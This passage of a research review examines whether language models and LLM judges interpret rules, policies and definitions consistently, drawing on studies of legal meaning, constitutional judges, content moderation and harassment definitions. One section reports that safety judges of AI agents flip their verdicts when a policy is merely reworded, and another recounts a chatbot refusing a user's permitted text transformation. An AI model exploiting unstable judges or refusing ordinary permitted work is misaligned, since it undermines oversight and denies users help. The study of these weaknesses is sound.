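The low score partly reflects a strict standard, since a model had to get all nine versions right to count as consistent. GPT-4, the strongest of the 15 models, gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the claims. About two-thirds of the stray answers came from four versions, three of which involved disagreement or negation. Some of these failures probably came from trouble with the word "not" rather than an unstable idea of an accessory. But even when the researchers left those four versions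 out, the models were unanimous in only about a third of cases.

The near-total inconsistency in this study is also a poor guide to the models of 2026, which are far more capable and may well handle negation without difficulty. The 15 models tested included GPT-2, from 2019, and several very small models. None of the 15 was a reasoning model, the type that works through a problem before answering. Six gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question for at least 127 of the 138 claims, whatever the claim was about.

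Agreement with people also varied. On the plain question, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the human majority 83% of the time when the researchers used the human data to choose the best cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

Martínez also put his 180 disputes to models, with more favourable results. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of non-lawyers in 140 disputes, one more than the courts did. The reasoning model o3 agreed with the majority of lawyers in 140, three fewer than the courts did. When he repeated a question in the same words, the models gave the same answer about 97% of the time, and raising the randomness setting to its maximum hardly changed this.

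A model that is very consistent on one wording can therefore still change its verdict when the wording changes. Purushothama and colleagues warn that this invites "prompt shopping", where someone who wants a particular outcome tries different wordings until the model gives it.

### Simulating the whole survey

Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, got a result that seems to contradict these findings. He had GPT-4o simulate Tobia's 2,835 participants, giving each a realistic demographic profile, and asked them about "vehicle". Their answers had almost the same distribution as the human ones. He reports no significant difference (p = 0.915) on the same kind of test that Engel and McAdams used.

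However, GPT-4o may have been trained on Tobia's results, which he published in 2020. It is also unclear how well the method would work for a word that nobody has surveyed. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), which used Claude 3.7 to simulate respondents to other surveys, found that such profiles helped mainly when they represented the real population. It warns that building demographic details directly into a profile may make it shallow.

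Even if Kruse's method works perfectly, it is compatible with the findings about instability. Kruse measured whether a simulated crowd divides in the same proportions as a real one, while Purushothama and colleagues measured whether a single model's verdict stays the same. A model could do well on either measure and badly on the other.

For example, suppose that agent A matches the public exactly by calling a bicycle a vehicle 67% of the time. A would enforce a ban on vehicles badly, because it would turn away about two in three cyclists and let the rest in, with no discernible reason for the difference. If agent B works the same way, the two disagree about 44% of bicycles. Over Tobia's 25 objects they disagree about 28% of the time, as often as two members of the public would.

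If both agents always give the majority's answer, they ban every bicycle and never disagree about any of the 25 objects. But surveying them in place of people would be misleading, because 100% of their answers would call a bicycle a vehicle, when a third of people don't. Martínez's models behaved more like these agents, giving nearly the same answer every time to questions that split people three to one.

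A parks department needs the second type of agent at its gates, but it could use a simulated survey before it writes the rule. If a third of the simulated visitors say a bicycle isn't a vehicle, the sign should mention bicycles.

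## Do differently trained models read the same written rule alike?

Two agents that each answer consistently can still disagree with each other, because different developers trained them on different data. Researchers measure how often this happens using judge models, which are language models that decide whether a text complies with a rule. Developers already rely on judge models to produce training data and to check whether AI agents behave safely, so one judge's interpretation of a rule can affect the behavior of many other systems.

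Suppose A and B give different verdicts at the park gate. There are four possible reasons:

- They understand the rule differently. A counts e-scooters as vehicles and B doesn't.
- They see the facts differently. Both would ban a motorbike, but B mistakes this one for a bicycle.
- They weigh conflicting rules differently. Both count an ambulance as a vehicle, but only B thinks that a rule about saving lives overrides the ban.
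- Their verdicts contain noise. A turns away a scooter that it let in an hour ago.

A disagreement rate counts all of these together, although a better definition of "vehicle" would help only with the e-scooter. Researchers can partly separate them by asking a judge the same question twice, which exposes noise, and by testing one rule at a time, which removes conflicts between rules. It is harder to tell whether two judges understood the rule differently or the case differently, and doing so usually requires looking at their reasons.

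### Five judges and 56 rules

He et al. tested rules one at a time. They took 56 principles from the list that Anthropic has since replaced and turned each into a requirement on a single answer, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five judge models then read real conversations between people and chatbots and gave a yes or no verdict on whether the chatbot had complied. Alibaba, Google and Meta released the judge models in 2024 and 2025 for anyone to download.

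For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed in 86% of conversations on whether an answer did "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and in 94% on whether it clearly recognised a right to equality and fair treatment. They disagreed least about respecting freedom of thought (21%) and opposing torture (24%).

These percentages treat a lone dissenter the same as a three-to-two split. To capture the difference, He and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the verdicts. If a share p of the judges say yes, the entropy is

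H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy of the judges' votes is 0 when they are unanimous and would be 1 if they split evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The average for the equality rule was 0.81. Together with the 94% figure, this implies that the judges split three to two in roughly half of the conversations and four to one in most of the others.

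Some of this disagreement could be noise. Suppose five judges understood a rule the same way, but each made a random mistake in 5% of cases. All five would be right 77% of the time (0.95^5), so they would disagree in about 23% of cases. That is about as often as they disagreed on torture and freedom of thought, so those two results are no evidence of different readings. To disagree in half of the conversations, each judge would have to be wrong about 13% of the time, which isn't absurd for models of this size applying vague rules. To explain the disagreement on the rule about humanity's benefit, the error rate would have to be about one in three.

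On the equality rule, the five judges failed to be unanimous in 94% of conversations, the same rate you'd expect if each had tossed a coin. They weren't guessing, though, because each judge always gave its most probable answer, which removes most of the variation between runs. He and colleagues also gave one of the five, Qwen2.5-32B, a dozen different instructions on how to interpret rules, and its verdicts varied less on the equality rule than on any of the other 55. So at least one judge applied the rule consistently, but differently from others.

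The judges may have disagreed mainly over how to treat answers that have nothing to do with equality. Most chatbot users want help with something like a spreadsheet. A correct answer about spreadsheets doesn't "clearly recognize" a right to equality, so a strict judge would fail it, while a relaxed judge would pass it because nothing in it conflicts with equality. He and colleagues point out that the standard training method never checks whether a principle is relevant to the case. If this explanation is right, the judges did understand the rule differently, but a definition of "equality" wouldn't have helped them agree.

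He and colleagues also tested more directly whether the judges read the rules differently. They told each judge to interpret the rules narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of the words, and then broadly, by their purpose. In conversations where this changed the verdict, they checked which reading matched the judge's verdict without either instruction. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average, but to different degrees, and for a few rules most of them leaned towards narrow ones. The design can't rule out that some judges misunderstood some conversations.

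### Three judges and OpenAI's Model Spec

Real rulebooks contain many rules that can conflict, and Zhang and colleagues looked for these conflicts by having AI models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model scored how far each answer favoured either value. On more than 220,000 requests, at least two of the twelve differed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most of them did.

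These figures don't show that the models read a rule differently, because the four companies train their models on different documents. Zhang and colleagues used a single text, the full Model Spec, when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 5,000 answers by OpenAI models. The three pairs of judges agreed on 68%, 72% and 77% of the answers.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. On average, the judges flagged 40% of answers as problematic. Two judges who each flagged a random 40% would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the judges close:

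κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers usually call 0.42 "moderate".

Claude was the strictest judge, flagging 48% of answers compared with o3's 36%, but strictness explains only part of their disagreement. If Claude had flagged every answer o3 did, plus some others, the two would have disagreed on about 13% of answers. They actually disagreed on 32%, which means that about one in ten answers was flagged by o3 but passed by Claude.

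In one of these disagreements, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The chatbot supplied a detailed outline without the two topics. Claude judged that this violated the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy, while o3 passed it because it contained no falsehoods. Both judges knew what the outline included and omitted, but they disagreed about the meaning of the rule, specifically whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate.

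In another case, Gemini and Claude disagreed about which of two principles in the Spec mattered more. A user asked a chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the chatbot declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a principle that lets the model push back as a conscientious employee would. Claude objected to the refusal, citing the permission to transform any text that the user supplies.

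Zhang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and concluded that most came from interpretation rather than oversight. That is good evidence that meaning and weighing both matter, but the kappa of 0.42 doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from each, or from noise.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of other rules. For the same scenario, it compared judges' verdicts on a rule shown alone with their verdicts on that rule shown as part of a full set. When the verdicts differed, judges were almost always more lenient with the full set. Many of the largest changes were on style rules such as "Be warm", but judges also became more lenient about some of the Model Spec's most important rules, including one about trying to prevent imminent real-world harm. The judges may have given other rules more weight,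 or missed this one in a long list. Either way, an organisation that tested each rule separately would overestimate how strictly a judge enforces the whole set.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

The simplest way to measure noise is to ask the same judge the same question twice, and the results vary a lot between studies. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) asked models which of two answers a written principle favoured. Different models agreed 72.2% of the time, but a single model agreed with its own earlier verdict only 80.5% of the time. The paper attributes a substantial part of the disagreement to interpretation. But on these figures, two models that understood the principles identically and were this inconsistent would disagree about 20% of the time. That leaves only about 8 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement, or 30%, for differences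 between the models.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) found much less noise when six models judged Korean customer-support conversations. For five of the six, verdicts agreed across three runs with a kappa of at least 0.85. The average kappa between models from different companies was only 0.55 with the rules in Korean and 0.71 with them in English. These averages rose to 0.64 and 0.78 when the models had to write out their reasons before deciding, so some of the disagreement may have come from verdicts given without enough reasoning.

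The same paper also tests meaning fairly directly. In 36 cases, a rule had an exception, and the client described the situation it covered only indirectly. A judge who read the exception literally would refuse to apply it, while one who considered its intention would apply it. GPT-5.4 nano took the literal view in about 90% of its verdicts, and two Gemini models did so about half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more literal with Korean rules (78%) than with English ones (65%). The language of the rule therefore made a difference for at least one judge, although ontologies often attach labels in several languages to a single identifier on the assumption that the labels are interchangeable.

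### Rewording a policy without changing it

In the insurance claim tests, models often changed their verdicts when the question was rephrased. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, instead reworded the rule, a safety policy for AI agents. They replaced phrases with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), changed the sentence structure, or moved the exceptions into a section at the front. Three people had to agree that each new version kept the same scope, exceptions and strictness. LLM judges then read records of what AI agents had done and labeled each one safe or unsafe.

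Weng and colleagues measured how often verdicts changed when they reworded a policy, then subtracted how often verdicts changed when they reran the original wording. As a control, they compared a strict policy with a lenient one, where verdicts should change.

| Judge | Changed on rerun | Extra changes after rewording | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
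| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The judges clearly responded to the policy, since nearly all the changes in the control went from unsafe to safe. But Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini also changed their verdicts after rewordings that should have made no difference. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond its usual noise. In one case, a judge that had called an agent's behaviour unsafe in every run switched to "safe" when the exception moved, although the exception was irrelevant.

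A judge that does this is giving unstable verdicts rather than applying a different idea of safety, but rerunning the same prompt wouldn't expose the instability. GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite problem. It changed 7 to 9% of its verdicts after each type of rewording, but it changed almost as many when nothing had been reworded, so the rewording probably explains few of the changes.

The judges also changed their verdicts on largely different cases. For any two judges, both changed their verdict on less than 20% of the cases where either did. Someone who tests a policy's wording on one model therefore learns little about how it will work on another.

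GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large, cutting-edge model among the five, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than on a rerun. This suggests that sensitivity to wording may fade as models improve, though one model can't establish a trend. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile because 31% of its changes fell on cases marked as clear in the human labels. That seems harsh, since ordinary noise could account for those changes too.

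Even irrelevant additions had some effect. When Weng and colleagues added details such as version numbers and audit dates to the policy, the small judges changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of their verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Part of this was noise, but it suggests a problem with labelling each version of a rule to keep it stable, since the label could affect how a model applies the rule.

With the same policy and the same cases, many of them deliberately ambiguous, pairs of judges agreed between 63% and 88% of the time.

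### Which clause did the post break?

Content moderators have to decide whether a post breaks a policy and which part of the policy applies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gave models the policy of Bluesky, a social network, divided into 177 rules. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, usually chose the same label for a post. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had flagged, they scored 0.78 on a measure of agreement similar to kappa.

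Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their decisions. When the two models agreed on a label, they tended to rely on the same rules (a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each cited them). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. One post aimed the same crude insult at Christ and the reader. Gemma called it intolerant because it targeted Christians, and Qwen called it rude because of the language. When Gemma found a post rude and Qwen found it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it.

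This suggests that the models interpreted the policy differently and weren't just making random errors. But a model that has labelled a post "rude" will naturally cite the rule about rudeness, so the citation may be a result of the verdict rather than the reason for it, which weakens the evidence.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, give a reason for caution about such explanations. They asked language models and specialised moderation systems whether 300 posts used a slur as an insult or in the friendly, "reclaimed" sense that members of the targeted group sometimes give it. When the researchers added definitions of both senses, the models repeated the definitions' vocabulary in their explanations, whichever verdict they gave. "Reclamatory" became one of the most distinctive terms in their explanations of why a slur was *not* reclaimed. With the definitions, some models agreed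 with the correct labels more often and others less often.

The study also shows that a model can seem to misunderstand a rule when it lacks a relevant fact. Whether a slur is friendly depends heavily on who wrote it, which the text of a post often doesn't reveal. The people who supplied the correct labels belonged to the affected communities and assumed that the author did too. When given no definitions, the models weren't told to make this assumption. Kappa between the systems and these people ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 overall, and some of this poor agreement may reflect what the models didn't know about who wrote the posts.

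### Experts who disagree with each other

Two of Majumdar's co-authors judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute, and they also agreed little (a kappa of 0.27). If people can't settle these cases, it seems wrong to attribute the models' disagreements to their training.

In *Manufactured Divisiveness*, Ferrara (2026) had three human experts and nineteen models judge whether each of 102 tweets was hostile or divisive towards some group. The tweets came from state-backed influence campaigns and were chosen to lie close to the line between hateful and merely divisive content. The experts were unanimous on 63% of the tweets, and kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.37 to 0.50. No model scored above 0.60 against the experts' majority view.

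Each expert also had a different closest match among the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed well with one expert (0.71) but poorly with the other two (0.36 and 0.48). With nineteen models and only 102 tweets, luck partly determines which model matches an expert best, but that gap is large. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the expert it matched best both did not readily call a tweet hostile. The models as a whole also grouped mainly by how readily they flagged a tweet, not by size or age.

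The choice of cases matters as much here as in the park example. Ferrara's own detector, built on a small language model, had a kappa of 0.82 with a human on a random sample of 100 posts, but only 0.44 with the experts' majority on the borderline tweets.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern across 14 studies in which people had sorted texts into categories. Models disagreed with one another much more on the texts that had divided the human coders. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the instructions rather than from errors peculiar to a model. The finding can't distinguish an unclear rule from an unclear text, but it does suggest that many disagreements between models are about cases in what Hart called the penumbra.

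That doesn't help someone who needs a consistent rule. Even if a platform keeps the wording of its policy the same, replacing one of Ferrara's models with another may change what counts as a violation as much as replacing one expert with another would.

### Two remedies

He et al. tried to reduce disagreement in two ways. One was to tell every judge how to interpret the rule. They wrote twelve such instructions, two based on broad theories of legal interpretation and ten on the canons lawyers use, and tested each on the five rules that had divided the judges most.

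Most of the instructions helped, but none worked best for every rule. For the equality rule, average entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when the judges treated any list in the rule as complete, but only to 0.79 when they followed the ordinary meaning of the words. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one instruction removed more disagreement where the judges had been divided than it added where they had been unanimous. An average of 0.55 means that the judges still split in more than half of the conversations, which fits Hart's view that canons of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it.

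The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small language model proposed new versions, and a program kept those that led to more agreement. Here the "judges" were a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, following each of the twelve instructions in turn. On 5,000 new conversations, the best rewrites nearly eliminated disagreement. The rules appear here in shortened form:

| Original: an answer must... | Rewritten: an answer must... | Average entropy |
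|---|---|---|
| oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.27 → 0.03 |
| respect people's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| respect freedom of thought, speech and religion | contain nothing that violates them | 0.32 → 0.05 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.41 → 0.03 |
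| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.34 → 0.02 |

The first three changes turn a duty into a ban. An answer about spreadsheets doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly doesn't promote it either, so the judges no longer have to decide whether silence is enough to comply. The new rule is also weaker, because a chatbot could describe torture with complete indifference and still comply. When seven people compared the old and new versions, a majority thought each of these rewrites had mostly kept the original meaning.

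Other rewrites were less successful. One attempt to clarify the rule about long-term risks to humanity required every answer to include at least one original "song or rhyme" promoting safe behaviour. Judges could easily agree on whether an answer contained a song, but the rule no longer had much to do with those risks.

It is also unclear whether the successful rewrites would make different models agree, because He and colleagues tested them on only one model. The rules that gave this model trouble under different instructions weren't the ones the five models disagreed about most. Rewriting greatly improved the torture and freedom-of-thought rules, but the five models had disagreed least about those. They had disagreed most about the equality rule, which the researchers never selected for rewriting because it gave the one model almost no trouble.

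## When do identifiers and tighter definitions bring agents into agreement?

A fixed vocabulary is most likely to work in a place like a factory, where someone has already listed and named every station on the production line, and no new station appears until engineers build one. Nobody has such a list of everything that might arrive at a park gate.

### Six stations and a list of names

Chethan's experiment shows how much a closed list of identifiers can help. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, answered routine questions that a quality engineer might ask. When the model could invent identifiers, only 14 of the 72 queries gave a correct result, compared with all 72 when it was restricted to the list.

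The software checks each name in a query before the query reaches the database. If a query from the model contains "BOND-1", the software rejects it and returns the valid names, and the model tries again with "S4". The valid names come from the loaded configuration, so the same program works for aircraft parts and medicines.

This configuration, which Chethan calls an ontology, is a file of about 700 lines with no axioms for a reasoner to use. It records information about each station, such as possible defects and the certificates operators need. Chethan assessed the benefit of this extra information only informally, and concedes that a plain list of allowed values would probably have prevented most of the invented names. The experiment is therefore better evidence for closed lists than for ontologies.

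On a different platform, Chethan had seen several agents become inconsistent with one another. They could call one machine "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area", and one agent could use version 1 of the station list while another used version 2. The proposed remedy is to make all agents in a session load the same version and to record that version with every result. This should work, for the same reason that version numbers would have protected the assembler from its supplier's new definition of "capacity". But the experiment tested one model at a time, so it doesn't show how much the remedy improves agreement between agents.

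Another approach is to let agents keep their own terms and translate between them. Fleming, De Saint Marc and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-agent Systems*, describe software that sits between agents and rewrites "Client_ID" as "customer_uuid" when the receiver needs it. In their harder example, one agent takes "User" to mean a database entry and another takes it to mean a session in progress. Someone logged in on a phone and a laptop is one user to the first agent and two to the second. Because both agents use the same word, the software has to detect the difference in meaning before it can translate.

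Chethan's factory doesn't have this problem because it is a simulation whose author knew every station in advance. In an old factory with undocumented equipment, someone would first have to find out what equipment was there. Chethan also assumes that people have already agreed on the definitions, and notes that two business units may define "cycle time" differently. With a closed list, both units can ask about the same station, S4, but they may still disagree about whether its cycle time includes loading the machine.

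### Deadlines and a four-tonne ambulance

Some legal rules also need so little interpretation that a computer can apply them. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose that a language model should translate laws into a formal language and a small conventional program should check the result. They expect this to work best for deadlines, tax sums and eligibility rules, which they think leave no room for competing interpretations.

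German law has precise rules for counting time. Suppose a letter arrives on Friday 29 January 2027 and gives someone a month to reply. The month would end on 29 February, but 2027 has no such date, so the period ends on the 28th. That is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday 1 March. Any two programs that implement these rules correctly will agree on the date for every letter. This is useful because missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims against lawyers, according to a figure Heydari and Leowald cite.

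Their formal language extends Catala, a programming language that represents laws as general rules with exceptions. A program follows the general rule if no exception applies, follows the exception if one applies, and reports a conflict if two apply. Suppose the park bans vehicles, with one exception that admits emergency vehicles and another that keeps out anything over three tonnes. A four-tonne ambulance meets both exceptions, so the program reports a conflict for people to resolve. Without the program, A might admit the ambulance and B might turn it away, and nobody would know that the rules caused the disagreement. Catala has helped expose a mistake in the software that calculates French family benefits.

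The program can't determine whether something is a vehicle. Even the German deadline depends on when the letter "arrived", which is debatable if the postman left it with a neighbour.

Heydari and Leowald accept that such questions need judgment, and offer a weaker guarantee for them. In American constitutional law, whether Congress may regulate an activity can depend on five factors, including whether the activity is "economic in nature". Their checker would make sure that a legal argument addressed all five in the right order and drew valid conclusions from the answers. But a language model would supply those answers, so two models could disagree about whether the activity was economic and both arguments could pass.

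Even the stronger guarantee doesn't cover translation errors. If the language model mistranslates the law, the checker will confirm that a wrong answer follows from the wrong rule. Heydari and Leowald propose testing the translation against worked examples from legal commentaries to find such errors, but they haven't yet compared their design with other legal AI systems. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into grammatically valid Catala code 88.8% of the time, though valid code can still encode the wrong rule.

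### A definition of 300 lines

Harassment is much less clear-cut than a deadline, but a long enough definition can still make models agree about it. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime for the security company Cisco. Their definition of harassment is over 300 lines long. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and it also includes exclusions, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases.

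Six models applied these definitions to real ChatGPT conversations, 1,200 for each category. They also applied a one-paragraph definition of each category to the same conversations. The models judged separately whether the user intended harm and whether harmful content appeared. Berlin and Swanda then weighted the results to reflect how rare harmful conversations are in practice. For intent to harass, the other five models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 this often:

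| Model | Disagreements per 1,000, paragraph | Disagreements per 1,000, long definition | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 57 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 24 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 16 times |
| Safeguard 20B | 15.3 | 2.8 | 5 times |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 7 times |

The 57-fold reduction is the largest of 30 results. The long definition reduced disagreement in all 30, but sometimes only slightly. For example, Gemini's disagreements with Opus about whether hateful content appeared fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, a change within the margin of error.

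GPT-5.4 Nano, the weakest model, improved by a much smaller factor than GPT-5.4 Mini and still disagreed with Opus about 15 times as often as Mini did. In 93% of the disagreements between Nano and Opus about whether to flag a conversation at all, Nano flagged it and Opus did not. Nano tended to react to a harmful keyword and ignore the exclusions, such as by treating a fictional character as a real target. A long definition therefore helps most when the agents can follow all of it. Berlin and Swanda warn that as exceptions accumulate, some definitions may become too complicated even for the best current models.

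People disagreed more often than models did when applying the long definitions. Berlin and Swanda gave three people and three leading models the same definitions and 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The people disagreed with one another about non-violent crime in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the models. On harassment, the rates were 4.3% and 3.8%, a difference of about two conversations.

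One type of request may explain much of the gap on non-violent crime. About 100 of the requests resembled "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" The definition explicitly covers piracy, but three of the four people who labelled these requests didn't flag them. Berlin and Swanda think the labellers relied on a feeling that piracy isn't really a crime. If so, a definition that gets models to agree with each other may still surprise the people whose conversations the models judge.

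### Agreement through exclusion

The long definition of harassment produced agreement partly by excluding many cases. It rules out fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI, and it requires every element to be unambiguously present before a model flags a conversation. Cisco's system flags about nine conversations in 1,000 as harassment. With the paragraph definition, Mini and Opus disagreed on 23 in 1,000, so many of their disagreements must have been about conversations that Cisco's system did not flag as harassment.

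The closed list of vehicles gave A and B perfect agreement but let in bulldozers, so it also matters whether a long definition covers what it should. The first long version of the harassment definition missed 65% of the HarmBench conversations that people had labelled as harassment, and a later version missed 48%. Some of those labels may be wrong, since the people didn't always follow the definition. But 17 of the conversations the first version missed were requests to fabricate defamatory claims about named politicians. It missed them because it excluded political criticism, which looks like a fault in the definition.

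Rewriting a short rule doesn't reliably make different models agree on how to apply it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, models rewrote short principles after seeing examples of where each had succeeded and failed. Different models then agreed 73.0% of the time on which answer a principle favoured, barely more than the 72.2% without the rewriting. Agreement on whether a principle applied at all fell slightly, mainly because of GPT-5.4 Nano. The rewriting was meant to help the principles predict people's preferences, so this isn't a direct test of Berlin and Swanda's method, but it suggests that better wording isn't enough without rulings on specific cases.

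### Turning disagreements into rulings

Berlin and Swanda find most of their borderline cases by looking for disagreements between models. They have models from different companies label real conversations using a draft definition. When two models disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a section of the definition and drafts an amendment. A person accepts, changes or rejects it, and the models label the conversations again to check that the disagreement is gone and no new ones have appeared.

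Each investigated dispute adds a permanent ruling to the definition, which grows much as case law does. Later versions of the harassment definition, for example, specify that a threat quoted in a news report isn't harassing content, but that a user who asks for help wording a threat does show intent.

The same method would work on A and B. Three rulings, on e-scooters, delivery robots and tanks on plinths, would remove all their disagreements about the ten objects. Finding the disputes is difficult, because some cases, such as a tank on a plinth, hardly ever occur. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that looking for disagreements may not be enough to find rare cases. This search also misses any case that all the models get wrong in the same way.

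The definitions worked on conversations that Berlin and Swanda hadn't used to refine them. Most of these new conversations were probably harmless or similar to cases the definitions already covered. The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of these disagreements and found that most were genuinely ambiguous, with the models relying on different parts of the same document.

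Opus and GPT-5.4 disagreed about a user's question on how people smoke meth. The definition of non-violent crime included a ruling that "How do people pirate software?" was a request for information. Opus classified the meth question the same way, but GPT-5.4 flagged it as seeking help with a crime. Berlin and Swanda called the case ambiguous because meth is more serious than piracy. The ruling on piracy didn't settle whether the seriousness of the crime should matter.

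Some cases had no ruling to extend. One HarmBench request was for an article arguing that the Armenian genocide's death toll was "grossly inflated". The definition of hate speech covered glorifying hate but didn't mention genocide denial, and only one of four people flagged the request.

Berlin and Swanda tried to deal with doubtful cases by adding a general instruction on how cautiously to flag, with levels such as "HIGH" and "MODERATE". The models interpreted the levels differently. Hart had warned of a similar problem with the canons of interpretation, which themselves need interpreting.

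### Reasoning from decided cases

Heydari and Leowald are optimistic that past decisions will settle more and more new cases. They draw on John Horty, who argues that a precedent ranks the reasons for and against a decision. Suppose a court rules that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can go fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The ruling ranks danger above recreation. A later court must ban a motorised scooter that poses the same danger, and must allow a child's tricycle, which doesn't. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking.

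This would help A and B if they agreed that e-scooters can endanger pedestrians. But they might not, especially if the scooter is limited to a jogging pace. The undecided area also won't shrink unless courts weigh reasons faster than new ones appear. A delivery robot has nobody on board, which may be a reason to treat it differently, and courts ruling on mopeds would not have considered that.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions guide new ones better than written guidelines do. Their system searches for past cases with text similar to the new case. A person or a language model selects the good precedents, and the decisions in those cases determine the verdict. They tested this on comment removal in three Reddit communities and on ratings of how toxic posts are by two population groups.

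Past cases seem to help most when they limit discretion. Using them raised language models' agreement with a group's own verdicts by 21 to 33 percentage points, and people's by 16 to 23 points. The gains were statistically significant for four of the five groups when the precedents were binding, but for none when the deciders could consult the precedents and then make up their own minds.

Chen and Zhang measured how well decisions matched the group, not how well models agreed with each other. But matching the group also limits how much models can disagree. If two agents each match a group's yes-or-no verdicts 90% of the time, they can disagree on at most 20% of cases. If the decider rejects every retrieved case as irrelevant, the method has no obvious answer. Two agents that measure similarity differently could also retrieve different precedents for the same post.

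Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI developers should learn from how judges combine rules with decided cases. On Caputo's account, a judge looks for a pattern in the precedents and extends it to the new case. If several patterns fit equally well, the judge chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy. The less a case resembles earlier ones, the more the judge's values matter. Two AI systems trained on the same rules and precedents could therefore agree on familiar cases and differ on unfamiliar ones, because the precedents don't determine which values each system applies.

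### Should models agree about contested words?

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects to treating disagreement between models as a fault to remove. It uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate that people would otherwise have had. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT which of its library books depicted "sex acts", because a new state law prohibited such books in school libraries. A yes-or-no answer does not show that the Bible is a borderline case.

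Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the same criticism of He and colleagues, who tried to rewrite rules until judges agreed. In their view, models that disagree about whether an answer benefits humanity are disagreeing about a moral question on which reasonable people differ. They think agreement among all the models might have been worse, because it would have suggested a consensus that doesn't exist. A few companies build the leading models, and many products rely on the same ones, so a shared interpretation could spread without anyone arguing for it.

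Related models can share biases, so their agreement doesn't prove that a definition is clear. Berlin and Swanda used models from different companies for this reason, but all six came from three companies. Even with the one-paragraph definition of hate speech, Opus and Gemini disagreed about intent in only 1.5 conversations per 1,000, so the long definition can't explain most of their agreement. That agreement may have come from similar training or from the rarity of hate speech. The harassment result is stronger evidence that the text mattered, because the same models disagreed far less under the long definition, and similar training alone can't explain that drop.

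Gur-Arieh and colleagues rely mainly on examples, and not all of them suggest that models are converging. For instance, they cite research in which different models had different implicit definitions of "hate speech". They regard both agreement and disagreement between models as harmful, because in either case a model makes a contestable choice without acknowledging it. Their theory is therefore hard to refute by measuring agreement, but it does make clear that they want accountable people to make such choices openly.

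Long definitions partly meet this demand. A person at Cisco reviews each ruling, and the document records it. However, Berlin and Swanda didn't publish the definitions, because the definitions contain detailed examples of harmful behaviour. If a model flagged someone's message, that person would have no way to read the ruling or challenge it.

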